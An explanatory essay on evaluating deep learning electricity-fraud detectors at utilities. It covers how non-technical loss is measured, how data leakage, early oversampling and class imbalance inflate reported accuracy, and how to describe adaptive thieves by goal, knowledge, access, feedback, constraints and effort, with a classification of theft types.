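# Testing whether deep learning fraud detectors in utilities hold up against attackers who adapt

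## How a utility looks for electricity fraud and where an attacker can interfere

Electricity fraud detection means finding customers who use electricity without paying for all of it. For a long time utilities did this with fixed rules, such as an alarm for any customer whose consumption fell far below its historical average. Machine learning now dominates the research, and some utilities use it to choose which customers to inspect. A detector here is a model that scores each customer using data about them, mainly meter readings, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

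Unlike most things engineers predict from meter data, such as tomorrow's demand, fraud involves someone who wants the prediction to be wrong. Thieves can often try to mislead the detector by stealing in a different way or by interfering with the data. A detector that did well on last year's thieves may therefore do badly on next year's. Testing for this requires knowing where in the system a thief can act.

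### Non-technical loss and its size

Some of the electricity that enters a distribution network turns into heat in lines and transformers, and engineers call this technical loss. Non-technical loss is electricity that the utility delivers but does not bill, because of theft, tampering, faulty meters or billing errors. USAID, formerly the US government's aid agency, also counts collusion with utility staff, and *The Challenge of Non-Technical Loss Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* (Glauner, Meira and colleagues, 2016) adds bribed meter readers and supplies that have no meter. Theft is usually the main component. Nobody measures non-technical loss directly. Brazil's electricity regulator, ANEEL, calculates it by subtracting technical losses from total losses, as its *Relatorio de Perdas de Energia Eletrica na Distribuicao 2023* (2024) explains.

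Canal Solar's trade-press report *Almost one-sixth of the energy injected into the grid was lost* gives the regulator's figure for Brazil's non-technical losses in 2025 as 45 TWh, or 7.1% of the energy that entered the distribution networks, at a cost of about R$11.5 billion. The 2024 loss was about 40 TWh, or 6.6%, according to Hein (2026), in *Consumers pay over R$7 billion per year to cover energy theft*. The increase does not necessarily mean that theft rose. Non-technical losses are what remains after subtracting technical losses from total losses, so they include billing errors as well as theft, and any error in the technical figure carries over to them. The technical figure for 2025, 45.2 TWh, was itself calculated. If it were 10% too low, the true non-technical loss would be about 10% smaller than the published one.

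Estimates in money also change with energy prices. Research from 2022 put the gas and electricity stolen in Great Britain at £0.9 billion to £1.4 billion a year. Ofgem (2025), the British energy regulator, quoted that research in its decision to approve a police unit for energy theft. It also gave the value of the same stolen volume at autumn 2024 prices as £457 million to £760 million, roughly half the earlier estimate. The most widely circulated global figure, $96 billion a year, comes from a consultancy's press release, Northeast Group's *$96 Billion Is Lost Every Year To Electricity Theft* (2017). It is nearly ten years old and includes billing errors, so it is a poor guide to theft today.

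### From the meter to the inspection and back

A smart meter in a small bakery records how much electricity the bakery uses in each short interval and sends the readings to the utility. *EnThM* (Banerjee, Mitra and Roy Chowdhury, 2026), a proposal for checking meter data at several levels of the grid, gives the usual interval as 15 to 30 minutes; some systems use an hour. At 15 minutes, the bakery's meter produces 96 readings a day, or about 35,000 a year. *EnThM* describes the readings as travelling from the home or business through a building network and a neighbourhood network to the control centre of a substation. The meters and this network make up the advanced metering infrastructure (AMI).

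Many utilities don't have advanced metering infrastructure (AMI). In West Java, the Indonesian state utility PLN still relies largely on monthly manual readings and, for prepaid customers, on records of token purchases. In *A Hybrid Stacking Ensemble Model with Multidimensional Features for Electricity Theft Detection*, Haramaini, Fitri and colleagues (2026) built a detector for 2.36 million customers there from 30 months of these records. A bakery in their data would have about 30 consumption figures, compared with tens of thousands for an AMI customer.

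The utility next either feeds the raw series of readings into the detector or computes features, which are summary numbers that an engineer thinks will separate thieves from honest customers. Monteiro, Castor and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Machine Learning Framework for Electricity Fraud Detection*, computed features from a Peruvian utility's monthly data. These include averages over 3 and 6 months, the longest run of months in which a customer used less than half of its own historical average, and the ratio of its consumption to that of similar customers. The West Java team also used information from outside the customer's meter, such as losses on the feeder (the line that supplies a neighbourhood) and how regularly the customer pays.

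The detector then produces a score, say between 0 and 1. In the Peruvian study the threshold was 0.6, stricter than the customary 0.5. Customers above the threshold go on an inspection list, which has to fit the number of visits the crews can make. If the bakery's consumption fell by half in March and has stayed low, it gets a high score and a visit. The technician may find a tampered meter, in which case the utility repairs it and can charge for the missing electricity, or may find that the baker has replaced an electric oven with a gas one.

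Either way, the result goes back to the utility's records, and the next version of the detector trains on it as a label of fraud or no fraud, which makes the system a loop. Which customers have labels depends on past detectors and inspectors, so the labels are a biased sample, and some are wrong. Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that their "non-fraud" class probably contains thieves whom nobody has caught.

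Deep learning detectors differ mainly in how they process the input. A feed-forward network takes a fixed list of numbers, usually features, and passes it through layers of weighted sums to produce a score. A convolutional network slides short filters along the series of readings, so it responds to local patterns, such as a dip that recurs every night. A recurrent network, most commonly a long short-term memory network (LSTM), processes the readings in order and carries a running summary forward to produce its score. These three designs need examples of fraud to train on, but an autoencoder does not. Engineers train it, usually on readings they presume honest, to compress a stretch of consumption and then rebuild it. The score is the error in the rebuilt version, which is larger when consumption is unusual. Detectors also commonly combine designs; Banerjee and colleagues list one that joins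 a convolutional network to an LSTM. Deep networks are less useful on monthly data. Haramaini and colleagues used ensembles of decision trees instead, reasoning that deep networks get their advantage mostly from readings taken more than once an hour.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Few customers commit fraud. Monteiro and colleagues report that fraud typically makes up less than 1 to 2% of the data, while about 4% of customers in the West Java records were fraudulent. The table shows an invented utility with 100,000 customers, of whom 1% steal electricity.

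| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 1,980 | 97,020 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,580 | 97,420 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of fraudulent customers that the detector flags, here 600 of 1,000, or 60%. The false alarm rate is the share of honest customers that it flags, here 1,980 of 99,000, or 2%. The hit rate is the share of flagged customers who are stealing, here 600 of 2,580, or about 23%. Even with a false alarm rate of 2%, more than three in four visits go to honest customers, because they far outnumber the fraudulent ones.

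These numbers describe a detector only at a particular threshold. If this utility's crews can make only 900 visits, it has to raise the threshold until 900 customers remain on the list. If 400 of them are thieves and 500 are honest, recall drops to 40%, the false alarm rate drops to about 0.5%, and the hit rate rises to 44%. The model is the same, but the utility has changed its operating point, which is the threshold it uses given how many false alarms or inspections it can handle. Recall means very little without an operating point. Glauner and colleagues illustrate this with a test set of 1,000 customers and one thief, where a detector that flags everybody has a recall of 100% but technicians have to visit all 1,000 addresses.

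### Where a thief can interfere

Methods of theft differ in where they interfere with this path. The crudest is to tap the line before the meter. Enlit's *Combatting fraud and theft in the smart grid*, a trade article, calls this direct theft and says it is often visible from the street. The stolen electricity never passes through the meter, but the meter's readings may still reveal the theft indirectly. If the baker moves an existing oven onto the illegal connection, metered consumption falls, and a detector can pick up the drop. If the oven was on that connection from the day the bakery opened, there is no drop to detect, and the utility needs another source of information, such as a balance meter on the transformer.

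When a thief tampers with the meter, the electricity still passes through it, but the meter records too little and sends the false reading over the network like any genuine one. A third method is to falsify the reading after the meter has recorded it, either on its way to the utility or in the utility's records. Bribing a meter reader is the older way to do this. Banerjee and colleagues consider a digital version, in which an attacker can intercept, replay or forge the messages that meters send. Falsifying readings gives a thief the most control, at least in principle, because the thief can choose each number instead of accepting whatever a tampered meter records.

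It is unclear how common digital fraud is. Banerjee and colleagues write that non-technical losses often result from cyberattacks, but this doesn't fit well with the regulators' accounts. ANEEL lists illegal connections, diversions, altered meters and errors, while Ofgem focuses on physical tampering, some of it sold as a service by organised criminals. A detector that holds up against forged messages has passed a demanding test, but that test may not represent the theft the utility actually faces.

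Two terms from machine learning security describe attacks on the detector itself, each at a different stage of the process. The first, evasion, happens between the customer's consumption and the score. The attacker manipulates the data fed to an already trained detector so that it raises no alarm. A baker who steals only as much electricity as keeps the bakery's record looking ordinary is practising evasion, whether by tampering or by falsifying readings.

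An attacker poisons a detector by feeding false readings or labels into the records on which the utility will train or retrain it, hoping that the next version will treat fraud as normal. Glauner and colleagues suspected that some of the wrong labels in their own inspection data came from technicians who had taken bribes or faced threats. A baker who bribes the inspector probably wants only to avoid the bill, but the bribe also puts a thief's readings into the training set with the label "honest", as a deliberate poisoner would want.

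A strategic attacker is anyone who chooses what to do based on what they know or guess about the detector. The guess can be as simple as "they look for sudden drops". The term isn't tied to one point on the path, and such a person might try evasion, poisoning or something else. Ofgem's decision gives some idea of how much thieves already adapt. It reports widespread social media content that teaches people how to steal energy, avoid detection by their supplier and behave during an investigation. It also reports that some customers switch supplier once suspicion arises. At the time of the decision, the first supplier's investigation then stopped, and the new supplier had no simple way to learn about it. Switching supplier interferes with the process between the inspection list and the visit. Even when the detector is right about such a customer, the theft continues and no confirmed case comes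 back as a label.

This is good evidence that thieves respond to enforcement, but weaker evidence that they respond to detection models, because Ofgem does not describe anyone altering their readings to evade a particular model. This difference matters when choosing which attacks to test.

### Why a billing problem matters to the grid

Electricity supply is critical infrastructure, and fraud detection affects it first financially. Of the losses in Brazil in 2024, consumers paid about R$7.1 billion through their tariffs and distributors absorbed about R$3.3 billion, according to Hein. Canal Solar reports that two companies, Light and Amazonas Energia, accounted for 31.2% of the country's non-technical losses in 2025 but only 5.8% of its low-voltage market. USAID's note on loss reduction describes utilities whose finances are too weak to maintain their equipment, which leaves existing customers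 with outages and unstable voltage.

Theft also puts load on equipment that wasn't sized for it. Ofgem mentions cannabis farms and cryptocurrency mining, which draw a lot of power for long hours and may overheat a transformer sized for billed consumption. Ofgem, citing the industry body Energy UK, also says that meter tampering causes one death every ten days in Great Britain, along with electric shocks, burns, house fires and gas explosions.

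A fraud detector does not control the grid, so missing a thief does not open a breaker. The utility keeps losing money, and a hazard may remain in place. When the detector flags an honest customer, a technician makes a wasted trip. A utility that discovers a weakness in its detector usually has time to retrain it, change the threshold or send more crews. Grid operators and their software, by contrast, act on measurements of voltage and power flow. An attacker who alters those measurements (false data injection) can lead them to take a harmful action, or to take none, while the network is under strain. The damage can come within minutes and reach uninvolved customers.

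## What a standard accuracy test measures and how it overstates performance

Researchers usually test a detector by hiding part of their labelled data. They train the detector on the rest and count its mistakes on the hidden part, the test set. If f is the trained detector, x a customer's readings and y the label, the test error on n hidden cases is

error = (number of cases where f(x) ≠ y) / n

A standard accuracy test estimates how often a detector will be wrong about new cases from the same source. When the test's conditions hold, the estimate is good. With 1,000 thieves in the test set and a measured recall of 95%, sampling error is about 1.4 percentage points either way.

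A standard accuracy test predicts how a detector will perform in use only under certain conditions. The test cases must be new to the detector and resemble the ones the utility will meet, including how common theft is. The source of the cases must also stay the same once the detector is in use, and thieves who adapt can break that condition. In a held-out test, the researchers fix the fraud examples before training starts, so no thief in the data is responding to the detector. Many published tests of theft detectors also fail to meet the other conditions, and the resulting overstatement is easier to measure.

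### Where the thieves in the data come from

Research on theft detection relies heavily on two public datasets. *CTGAN–ENN Resampling for Imbalanced Electricity Theft Detection* (Radeef, Yussof and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven earlier detectors, ten of which used data from China's State Grid, an Irish smart meter trial, or both.

The State Grid data cover 42,372 customers from 1 January 2014 to 31 October 2016, with one reading a day. State Grid marked 3,615 of them, or 8.5%, as thieves. Researchers generally take these labels as the truth, as *Towards Secure and Scalable Energy Theft Detection* (2026) does explicitly, so any thief State Grid missed counts as honest. The dataset's main attraction is that its labels come from a real utility. But about a quarter of the readings are missing, and daily totals hide anything a thief does within the day. Each customer also has a single label for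 all 1,035 days, so the data don't show when the theft began.

The Irish data are finer, which *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Electricity Theft Detection with Dynamic Billing and Load Monitoring* (2020) describes as half-hourly readings from more than 1,000 customers over 536 days in 2009 and 2010. Researchers treat all of these customers as honest, so they create synthetic theft by altering an honest day's readings with a formula. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) set out seven such formulas in *A Novel DDPM-based Ensemble Approach for Energy Theft Detection in Smart Grids*. One subtracts a fixed amount from every reading, and the other six are the usual set. The table applies those six to an invented day with four readings, in kWh.

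| What the formula reports | Readings | Day's total |
|---|---|---|
| The truth, for comparison | 1, 5, 4, 2 | 12 |
| Every reading times the same fraction | 0.5, 2.5, 2, 1 | 6 |
| Every reading times its own random fraction | 0.7, 1.5, 2.4, 0.4 | 5 |
| Zero for one stretch, the truth otherwise | 1, 0, 0, 2 | 3 |
| The day's average, every time | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 |
| The day's average times a random fraction | 2.1, 0.9, 1.8, 0.6 | 5.4 |
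| The day backwards | 2, 4, 5, 1 | 12 |

Some of these are reasonable models of theft. For example, a meter that under-records by a constant share would produce the first one. Others, such as reporting the average or reversing the order of the day's readings, are odd because they leave the total unchanged, so they save the customer money only if the price varies by the hour. On a flat tariff the utility loses nothing in these cases, but flagging them still raises a detector's recall.

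The formulas also leave marks that have little to do with theft. No occupied home uses exactly the same amount of electricity every half hour, so a detector can catch the flat line by checking whether the readings vary at all. Random fractions make neighbouring readings jump about more than appliances do. A deep network trained on thousands of such examples will learn these marks because they make it easy to reduce its training error, and it will score well on a test set made with the same formulas. High recall then means that the network recognises six formulas. It would catch the baker with the tampered meter only if that meter's readings followed one of them closely enough. Training on five formulas and testing on the sixth would be a simple way to get some idea of how well the network handles unfamiliar theft.

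Measured accuracy also depends on the size of the thefts, which the researcher chooses. Yuan and colleagues trained their detectors only on honest data, so the detectors could not learn the formulas used to generate the thefts. Even so, both these detectors and the older ones used for comparison were almost perfect when the thefts were as large as in earlier papers. When Yuan and colleagues made the thefts smaller, existing methods had a recall close to zero on the hardest ones to spot, at a 5% false alarm rate, and their own combined method reached about 50%. They tested only four customers from each of two datasets, one of them simulated, so the exact figures don't mean much. But changing one number in a formula can evidently make an almost perfect detector miss nearly all the thefts.

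They also found a flaw in an earlier test on data that included electric current as well as energy. To simulate theft, the earlier researchers had altered the energy readings but not the current. The two normally rise and fall together, so a detector could identify the theft from the mismatch. Nobody had established whether real thieves leave the same mismatch. With both series altered, the earlier methods missed most of the thefts among customers with irregular consumption.

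Despite this, researchers still use synthetic theft data. *Lightweight LSTM Model for Energy Theft Detection via Input Data Reduction* (Collier and Guha, 2025) used Spanish household readings with no labelled theft, so it generated thefts from six scenarios in an earlier paper. It explains that real datasets rarely contain labelled thefts.

### Near-copies on both sides of the split

Once the data are labeled, the researcher chooses which cases to hold back for testing. The simplest method is to pick them at random. This works when the cases are unrelated, but meter data contain many related cases. *Privacy-Preserving Electricity Theft Detection based on Blockchain* (2023) started with 107,200 honest Irish records and generated 643,200 theft records, six for each honest one. After balancing the classes, it used a random 80% of the records for training and 20% for testing. A split like this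 can put a household's readings for one Tuesday in the training set and a theft record made by halving those same readings in the test set. Information from the test cases then reaches the detector during training, which is called leakage.

The clearest measurements of how this affects a score come from a neighbouring field, the detection of attacks on grid control systems. In *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026), Hoque, Sharif and colleagues at the University of Oklahoma tested one detector, a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote), with four different splits of the data. The data were recordings of network traffic and electrical measurements, cut into 1,529 half-second windows, each from normal operation or one of five attacks.

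Their measure was macro-F1. For one class, F1 combines precision (the share of the detector's calls for that class that are right) with recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average over the classes, so a rare attack counts as much as a common one.

| Split | How it works | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled cross-validation | Cut the shuffled windows into five parts; test on each part after training on the other four | 0.96 |
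| Time blocks | The same, but each part is an unbroken stretch of time | 0.93 |
| Rolling origins | Train on everything before a given moment and test on the stretch just after it; repeat for eight moments | 0.88 |
| Final hold-out | Train on the first 75% of each class's timeline and test on the last 25% | 0.80 |

Hoque and colleagues attribute the drop from 0.96 to 0.93 to leakage, because windows half a second apart are nearly identical and shuffling scatters them across the training and test sets. They attribute the rest to drift, meaning that conditions change over the course of a recording. How much each contributes is uncertain, because the time-block score varied by 0.06 between parts, twice the supposed leakage effect, and the 0.80 comes from a single split with 381 test windows. A shortage of training data could also explain part of the fall, since the earliest rolling origins train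 on only half of the data. But scores tended to get worse at later origins, where the detector had more training data, which drift would produce and a shortage of data would not.

The same team ran five kinds of model through the shuffled and rolling-origin tests. All of them scored between 0.05 and 0.12 lower in the rolling-origin test. The largest drop, from 0.99 to 0.87, was for a time-delay neural network, which reads the current window together with the four before it. This is probably because its consecutive inputs share four of their five windows, so shuffling gave it test cases made mostly of training data. It ranked first in the shuffled test but behind both the random forest and another tree-based model in the rolling-origin test, so choosing a detector by its shuffled score would have meant choosing the wrong one.

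Even the 0.80 score may overstate performance. The dataset's creators recorded each attack class separately, so a model can score well by learning which recording a window comes from. The random forest relied most on the number of packets and their total length, which could easily reflect how busy the network was that day. Time-ordered splits don't fix this, because each one divides every recording into an earlier and a later part. Hoque and colleagues therefore treat all of these scores as upper bounds, even before accounting for the deliberate attacks they also tried. A utility would have the same problem if most of its confirmed thieves came from one district or one inspection campaign.

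How much a bad split inflates the score depends on the data. In *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026), 45.8% of the test rows had a near-copy in the training set when rows were split at random, nearly always from a few positions away in the same file. Holding out whole files instead lowered the macro-F1 of an otherwise unchanged tree-based model by 0.31. On simulated grids, where no test row had a near-copy, holding out whole days lowered macro-F1 by less than 0.03. Models also differed 27-fold in how strongly their scores depended on near-copies, and the most dependent models scored highest under the random split.

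For theft data, the equivalent precaution is to keep all of a customer's records on the same side of the train-test split. The State Grid data have one row per customer, so a random split already does this, although it doesn't test the detector on a later period. When a dataset has a separate row for each day or month, a random split can put the same customer's records on both sides, so the data should be split by customer instead.

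### What rarity does to a good score

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the detector gets right. Papers advertise it more readily than any other figure, but it is the least informative about theft. Suppose 4.2% of a utility's customers are fraudulent, about the share in the West Java records. A program that labels every customer honest would be 95.8% accurate without catching anyone. On the State Grid data, the same program would score about 91%.

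Recall and the false alarm rate are better, but the hit rate also depends on how common fraud is. If p is the share of customers who steal,

hit rate = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false alarm rate)

Take a detector with 95% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, and give it 100,000 customers.

| Share who steal | Thieves flagged | Honest customers flagged | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% |
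| 4.2% | 3,990 | 4,790 | 45% |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 0.28% | 266 | 4,986 | 5% |

The detector and its 95% accuracy are the same in every row. When 4.2% of customers steal, calling everyone honest would be slightly more accurate. At 1%, crews would visit 5,900 addresses to find 950 thieves. The table includes a 50% row because many researchers balance their data so that half the test cases are thefts. A utility can learn almost nothing about its own hit rate from precision measured on such a test set, unless someone recalculates it with a realistic share of thefts.

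The last row uses a real fraud rate, from the test set of the Peruvian study. The study's detector, another tree-based model, had an AUC of 0.999. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen fraudulent customer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. But the detector's F1 was 0.77. Both figures are possible because only 42 of the 15,006 customers in the test set were known frauds. An AUC of 0.999 means that, on average, one honest customer in a thousand scores higher than a fraudulent one. With almost 15,000 honest customers, that puts about 15 ahead of the average fraudulent customer in the queue for inspection.

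Changing the threshold changed precision and recall considerably but left the AUC the same. On monthly records, Monteiro and colleagues report a precision of 0.45 and a recall of 0.94 at a threshold of 0.5, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 at their preferred threshold of 0.6. The detector flagged 56 customers, 38 of whom were known frauds, which would be an excellent inspection list. With so few frauds, though, the customer-level recall of 90% could plausibly be anything from 78% to 96%. They also report that the top 5% of customers contain about 80% of the fraud, which is hard to reconcile with a list of 56 customers, 0.4% of the total, containing 90% of it.

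The random split of the data is a more serious reason for doubt. The researchers put 75% of monthly records in the training set and 25% in the test set. Unless they also kept each customer's months together, nearly every customer in the test set had other months in the training set. For a customer with twelve monthly records, the chance that all twelve land in the test set is less than one in ten million. A customer's records share the same label and many of the same features, such as average, highest and total consumption, so a model could score very well on this test by recognising customers from the training set.

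Monteiro and colleagues ran one test in time order, training on 2019 to 2021 and testing on 2022. The AUC was 0.51 and the F1 was 0.01, so the detector did little better than guessing. This test also used a different set of 222 automatically generated features, which the researchers blame for the poor result. They may be right, so the test doesn't establish that the 0.999 is an artefact. Running the original 45 features through the time-ordered split would settle the question, but none of the study's four scenarios did that, and a utility shouldn't rely on the 0.999 until someone does.

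### Balancing the data too early

Because thieves are scarce, researchers often add artificial ones for training. The most common technique is SMOTE (synthetic minority over-sampling technique). It takes a thief's record x₁, finds a similar thief x₂, and creates a new record somewhere on the line between them:

new record = x₁ + λ(x₂ − x₁), with λ a random number between 0 and 1

Researchers can legitimately add artificial thieves to the training set alone, as Monteiro and colleagues did. Adding them before splitting the data into training and test sets distorts the test in two ways. Some artificial thieves in the test set lie between two real ones in the training set, and some in the training set are partly made from real thieves in the test set, so the detector has more or less seen the test cases already. The test set also ends up with a far higher share of thieves than any utility has.

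*Development of Electricity Theft Detection and Mitigation in Smart Grid* (Shokoya, 2024), a doctoral thesis that used the State Grid data, seems to have balanced the classes with artificial thefts before setting aside the test set. Its final model, a convolutional network combined with a random forest, had an accuracy of 99.2% and a precision of 100%, meaning it raised no false alarms. The thesis recommends the model to utilities around the world. But the test results for the convolutional network on its own include about 11,000 thefts, and the whole dataset has only 3,615 thieves, so at least two thirds of the thefts in that test must be artificial. The size of the test set also suggests that the balancing came first. Balancing the full dataset gives 77,514 cases, and 30% of that is 23,254, very close to the roughly 23,200 in the thesis's results. If Shokoya did balance the classes first,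 only about one in eleven thefts in the test was real.

Radeef and colleagues used the same dataset but generated artificial thieves for the training set only, leaving the test set with its natural 8.5% share of thieves. Their best model had an AUC of 0.91, a recall of 69% and a precision of 45%, for an F1 of 0.54. It flagged 7.9% of honest customers. At a utility where 1% of customers steal, about 8% of the customers it flagged would be thieves. The two studies used different models and features, so the order of balancing and splitting may not explain the whole gap between 100% precision and 45%, but the lower figures are much more believable.

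Auditors in other fields have found the same mistake many times. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a popular dataset on telephone customers who cancel their contracts, summarises several of these investigations. Kapoor and Narayanan catalogued 294 papers in 17 fields with documented leakage, including preprocessing done before the split. Vandewiele and colleagues showed on medical data from around childbirth that applying SMOTE before the split inflates test accuracy. Kabane found the same on European credit card fraud data in a controlled comparison of the two orders. None of these investigations covers electricity theft, where an audit would be useful. The number of test cases is often enough to make a reader suspect the mistake, as it is with the thesis.

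A near-perfect score doesn't prove that the researchers made a mistake. Monteiro and colleagues got perfect precision and recall by customer when they restricted their data to a single substation. They warn that this group was unusually uniform, which may have made the problem too easy to be much use as a test.

### What a careful test is still good for

A utility can avoid most of these faults without new technology. It can put each customer's data in either the training set or the test set, test on a later period than it trained on, keep the natural share of thieves in the test set, and report recall and false alarms at the threshold it intends to use. The results will look worse than published ones but will better indicate how the detector would perform in use.

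Such a test rules out detectors that have learned nothing useful. Radeef and colleagues tried five models, including a deep network with an attention mechanism, which weighs parts of its input against one another. The network's AUC was close to perfect on the training data but only 0.37 on the held-out customers, which is worse than guessing. At the chosen threshold, it flagged nearly all of them. The researchers attribute this to the network treating a list of 50 features with no natural order as a sequence.

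A standard accuracy test also gives a utility a fair idea of how many thieves its crews would find next month if everyone kept behaving as before. Many thieves probably will, at least for a while, since someone who tampered with a meter three years ago may never think about it again. The test also lets the utility compare two detectors on equal terms, and a detector that misses last year's thieves is unlikely to catch people who try harder to evade it.

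No choice of train-test split can show how attackers would respond to a new detector, because every split only rearranges records that already exist. If the thieves in the 2022 data were reacting to anything, it was to whatever the utility was doing in 2022 or earlier. Once a new detector f is in service, customers may change their behaviour in response to it, so the readings it receives may depend on f itself. The archive doesn't contain those readings. To get them before deployment, someone has to act as the thief and choose what the meter reports based on what they know about f.

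## Describing the attacker by goal, knowledge, access and limits

A tester first has to decide what kind of attacker to simulate. An attacker who can rewrite every meter reading on a street will beat a detector that easily catches a single crudely tampered meter. A result such as "the detector caught 90% of attacks" therefore can't be interpreted without a description of the attacker, which security researchers call a threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. The detector's designers can dismiss every successful attack as unrealistic, and a critic can beat any detector by imagining an attacker who edits the billing database. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, points out that success rates from tests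 with different attackers can't be compared either.

Carlini and colleagues describe an attacker by goals, knowledge and capabilities. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the same three headings, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds computational effort. For electricity fraud, it helps to divide capabilities more finely, which gives six fields: the attacker's goal, what they know about the detector, what they can alter, what feedback they get, what constraints they face, and how much effort they can spend.

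### The goal is a lower bill

Many of the standard attack methods come from image recognition, where the attacker usually starts with a given picture and may change it only slightly, so that a person would still see the same thing. In symbols, the altered input x′ must satisfy D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures the difference from the original x and ε is a small number. An electricity thief has no such limit. Nobody at the utility sees the true readings, so a baker who uses 60 kWh and reports 6 gives nothing away by the size of the change. What matters to the thief is

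gain = sum over all intervals of price × (true use − reported use)

A detector that withstands small changes to its input may still miss large thefts. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning-based Energy Theft Detection in AMI*, Li, Yang and Sun (2020) dropped the limit on the size of the change. Their attacker looks for the smallest total consumption that the detector still classifies as normal.

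Reporting the smallest total consumption guarantees the lowest bill only if the price never changes. Suppose electricity costs 30 cents per kWh at peak times and 10 cents otherwise. A customer who reports 2 kWh at peak and 8 kWh off-peak owes $1.40, while one who reports the reverse owes $2.60. The attacker in Li and colleagues' test would consider these reports equally good because both total 10 kWh, but a real thief would prefer the first.

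Attackers can also exploit prices that rise with consumption. *Hidden Electricity Theft by Exploiting Multiple-Pricing Scheme in Smart Grids* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example using Shanghai's residential tariff, which charges more at peak times and raises the price in steps as a customer's annual consumption grows. Two customers use 2,000 and 7,600 kWh a year and together owe 5,267 yuan. If they collude and shift some of the heavy user's reported consumption to the light user, they owe 4,586 yuan, or 12.9% less. Their combined reported consumption stays the same at both peak and off-peak times, so the whole saving comes from the price steps, and a utility that searches for missing electricity will find none.

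### Knowledge, access and feedback

NIST distinguishes three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the training data and the model's design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it but may be able to submit inputs and see the results, and a gray-box attacker is somewhere in between. These labels are too coarse for a test description. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which examined defences for image classifiers, separately lists the model's architecture, its weights, the training algorithm, the training data and any randomness as things an attacker might know. A utility should add its detector's features and threshold to this list, because a thief who knows that the utility compares each customer with its own six-month average can use that knowledge without knowing the model's weights.

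The method of theft determines what a thief can alter, and falsifying messages allows more freedom than tampering with a meter. *Leveraging A New GAN-based Transformer with ECDH Crypto-system* (2024), which proposes a theft detector, describes a customer who lowers the readings by some percentage for a period of time. This description specifies the thief's goal and capability, but not whether the thief knows that a detector exists. The thief's influence also depends on the detector's inputs. The West Java detector used feeder losses and payment records, and controlling a meter does not give a thief control over the feeder's measurements.

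The main difference between electricity fraud and the attacks in the usual tests is how much feedback the attacker gets. Someone attacking an online image classifier can submit a picture, read the answer and try again within seconds. A utility normally runs its detector on its own servers, and the customer never sees the score. The customer learns of an alarm mainly when an inspector turns up. If no inspector comes, the customer can't tell whether the score was low or the crews were busy.

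*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) calls such systems invisible to their users. It also describes a 2021 contest in which teams had to evade phishing detectors with as few queries as possible, and the winners needed 320. A thief who got one answer a month would need almost 27 years to get that many. Thieves can speed this up by pooling their experience, and the social media content that Ofgem describes suggests that some do. Even so, allowing queries in every threat model, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends, is far more generous to a meter thief than to someone attacking an online service.

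### Constraints and effort

A household that only consumes electricity cannot report a negative reading, and Li and colleagues build this limit into their attack. Customers with solar panels or batteries can send power back to the grid, as Liu and colleagues note, so a test that includes them needs a different lower limit.

Timing also limits the thief, who has to falsify each reading before the utility collects it. This is easy if the thief invents the whole day's readings in advance. It is harder if the false readings depend on the true ones, because the thief has to set the morning's figures without knowing the evening's true readings. If the meter stores its readings and the utility collects them once a month, the thief can wait and edit them all together.

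The effort field should state the money and working hours an attack requires, which researchers seldom measure. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning from four leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human labour. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* argues that a defence is no more robust if it only slows the attack from one second to ten. That is right about computing time, but most customers won't attempt an evasion that takes a month of skilled work and saves $20.

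A complete description can be short. The baker wants the lowest bill over a year on a time-of-use tariff, and knows that the utility runs a neural network on half-hourly readings but does not know its weights. The baker can set any reading on the bakery's meter but cannot change other meters, and learns only whether an inspector comes. Readings must be zero or more, the transformer has a balance meter, and the baker will spend at most $300 and a weekend. If the tester changes only the access field, so that the baker can also alter the neighbours' readings, the balance meter may no longer reveal the theft, and the test result could be very different.

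### Seven classes of theft

*F-DETA* (Badrinath Krishna, Lee and colleagues, 2016) classifies thefts by whether they get past the checks utilities used at the time and by which tariffs make them profitable. The main check compares a balance meter's reading with the sum of the customers' readings plus calculated line losses. The tariffs are a flat rate, time-of-use prices that the utility publishes in advance, and real-time prices that follow the market.

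| Class | What the thief does | Passes the balance check? | Tariffs on which it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Uses extra electricity that goes unreported, while the reported readings stay typical | No | All three |
| 2A | Uses the normal amount and reports less | No | All three |
| 3A | Reports peak use as off-peak use, with the correct total | No | Time-of-use, real-time |
| 1B | As 1A, with the difference added to neighbours' readings | Yes | All three |
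| 2B | As 2A, with the difference added to neighbours' readings | Yes | All three |
| 3B | As 3A, with neighbours' readings altered to compensate | Yes | Time-of-use, real-time |
| 4B | Feeds a false high price to neighbours' automatic controls, so that they use less, and takes the electricity they are still billed for | Yes | Real-time only |

The baker whose oven was on an illegal connection from the start belongs in class 1A, and the one who moved an existing oven there belongs in 2A. Badrinath Krishna and colleagues believe that most theft worldwide is 1A, carried out by tapping lines, and concede that no method based on the customer's readings can detect it. Any test that simulates theft by altering readings therefore leaves out what may be the most common kind, however strong the attacker is.

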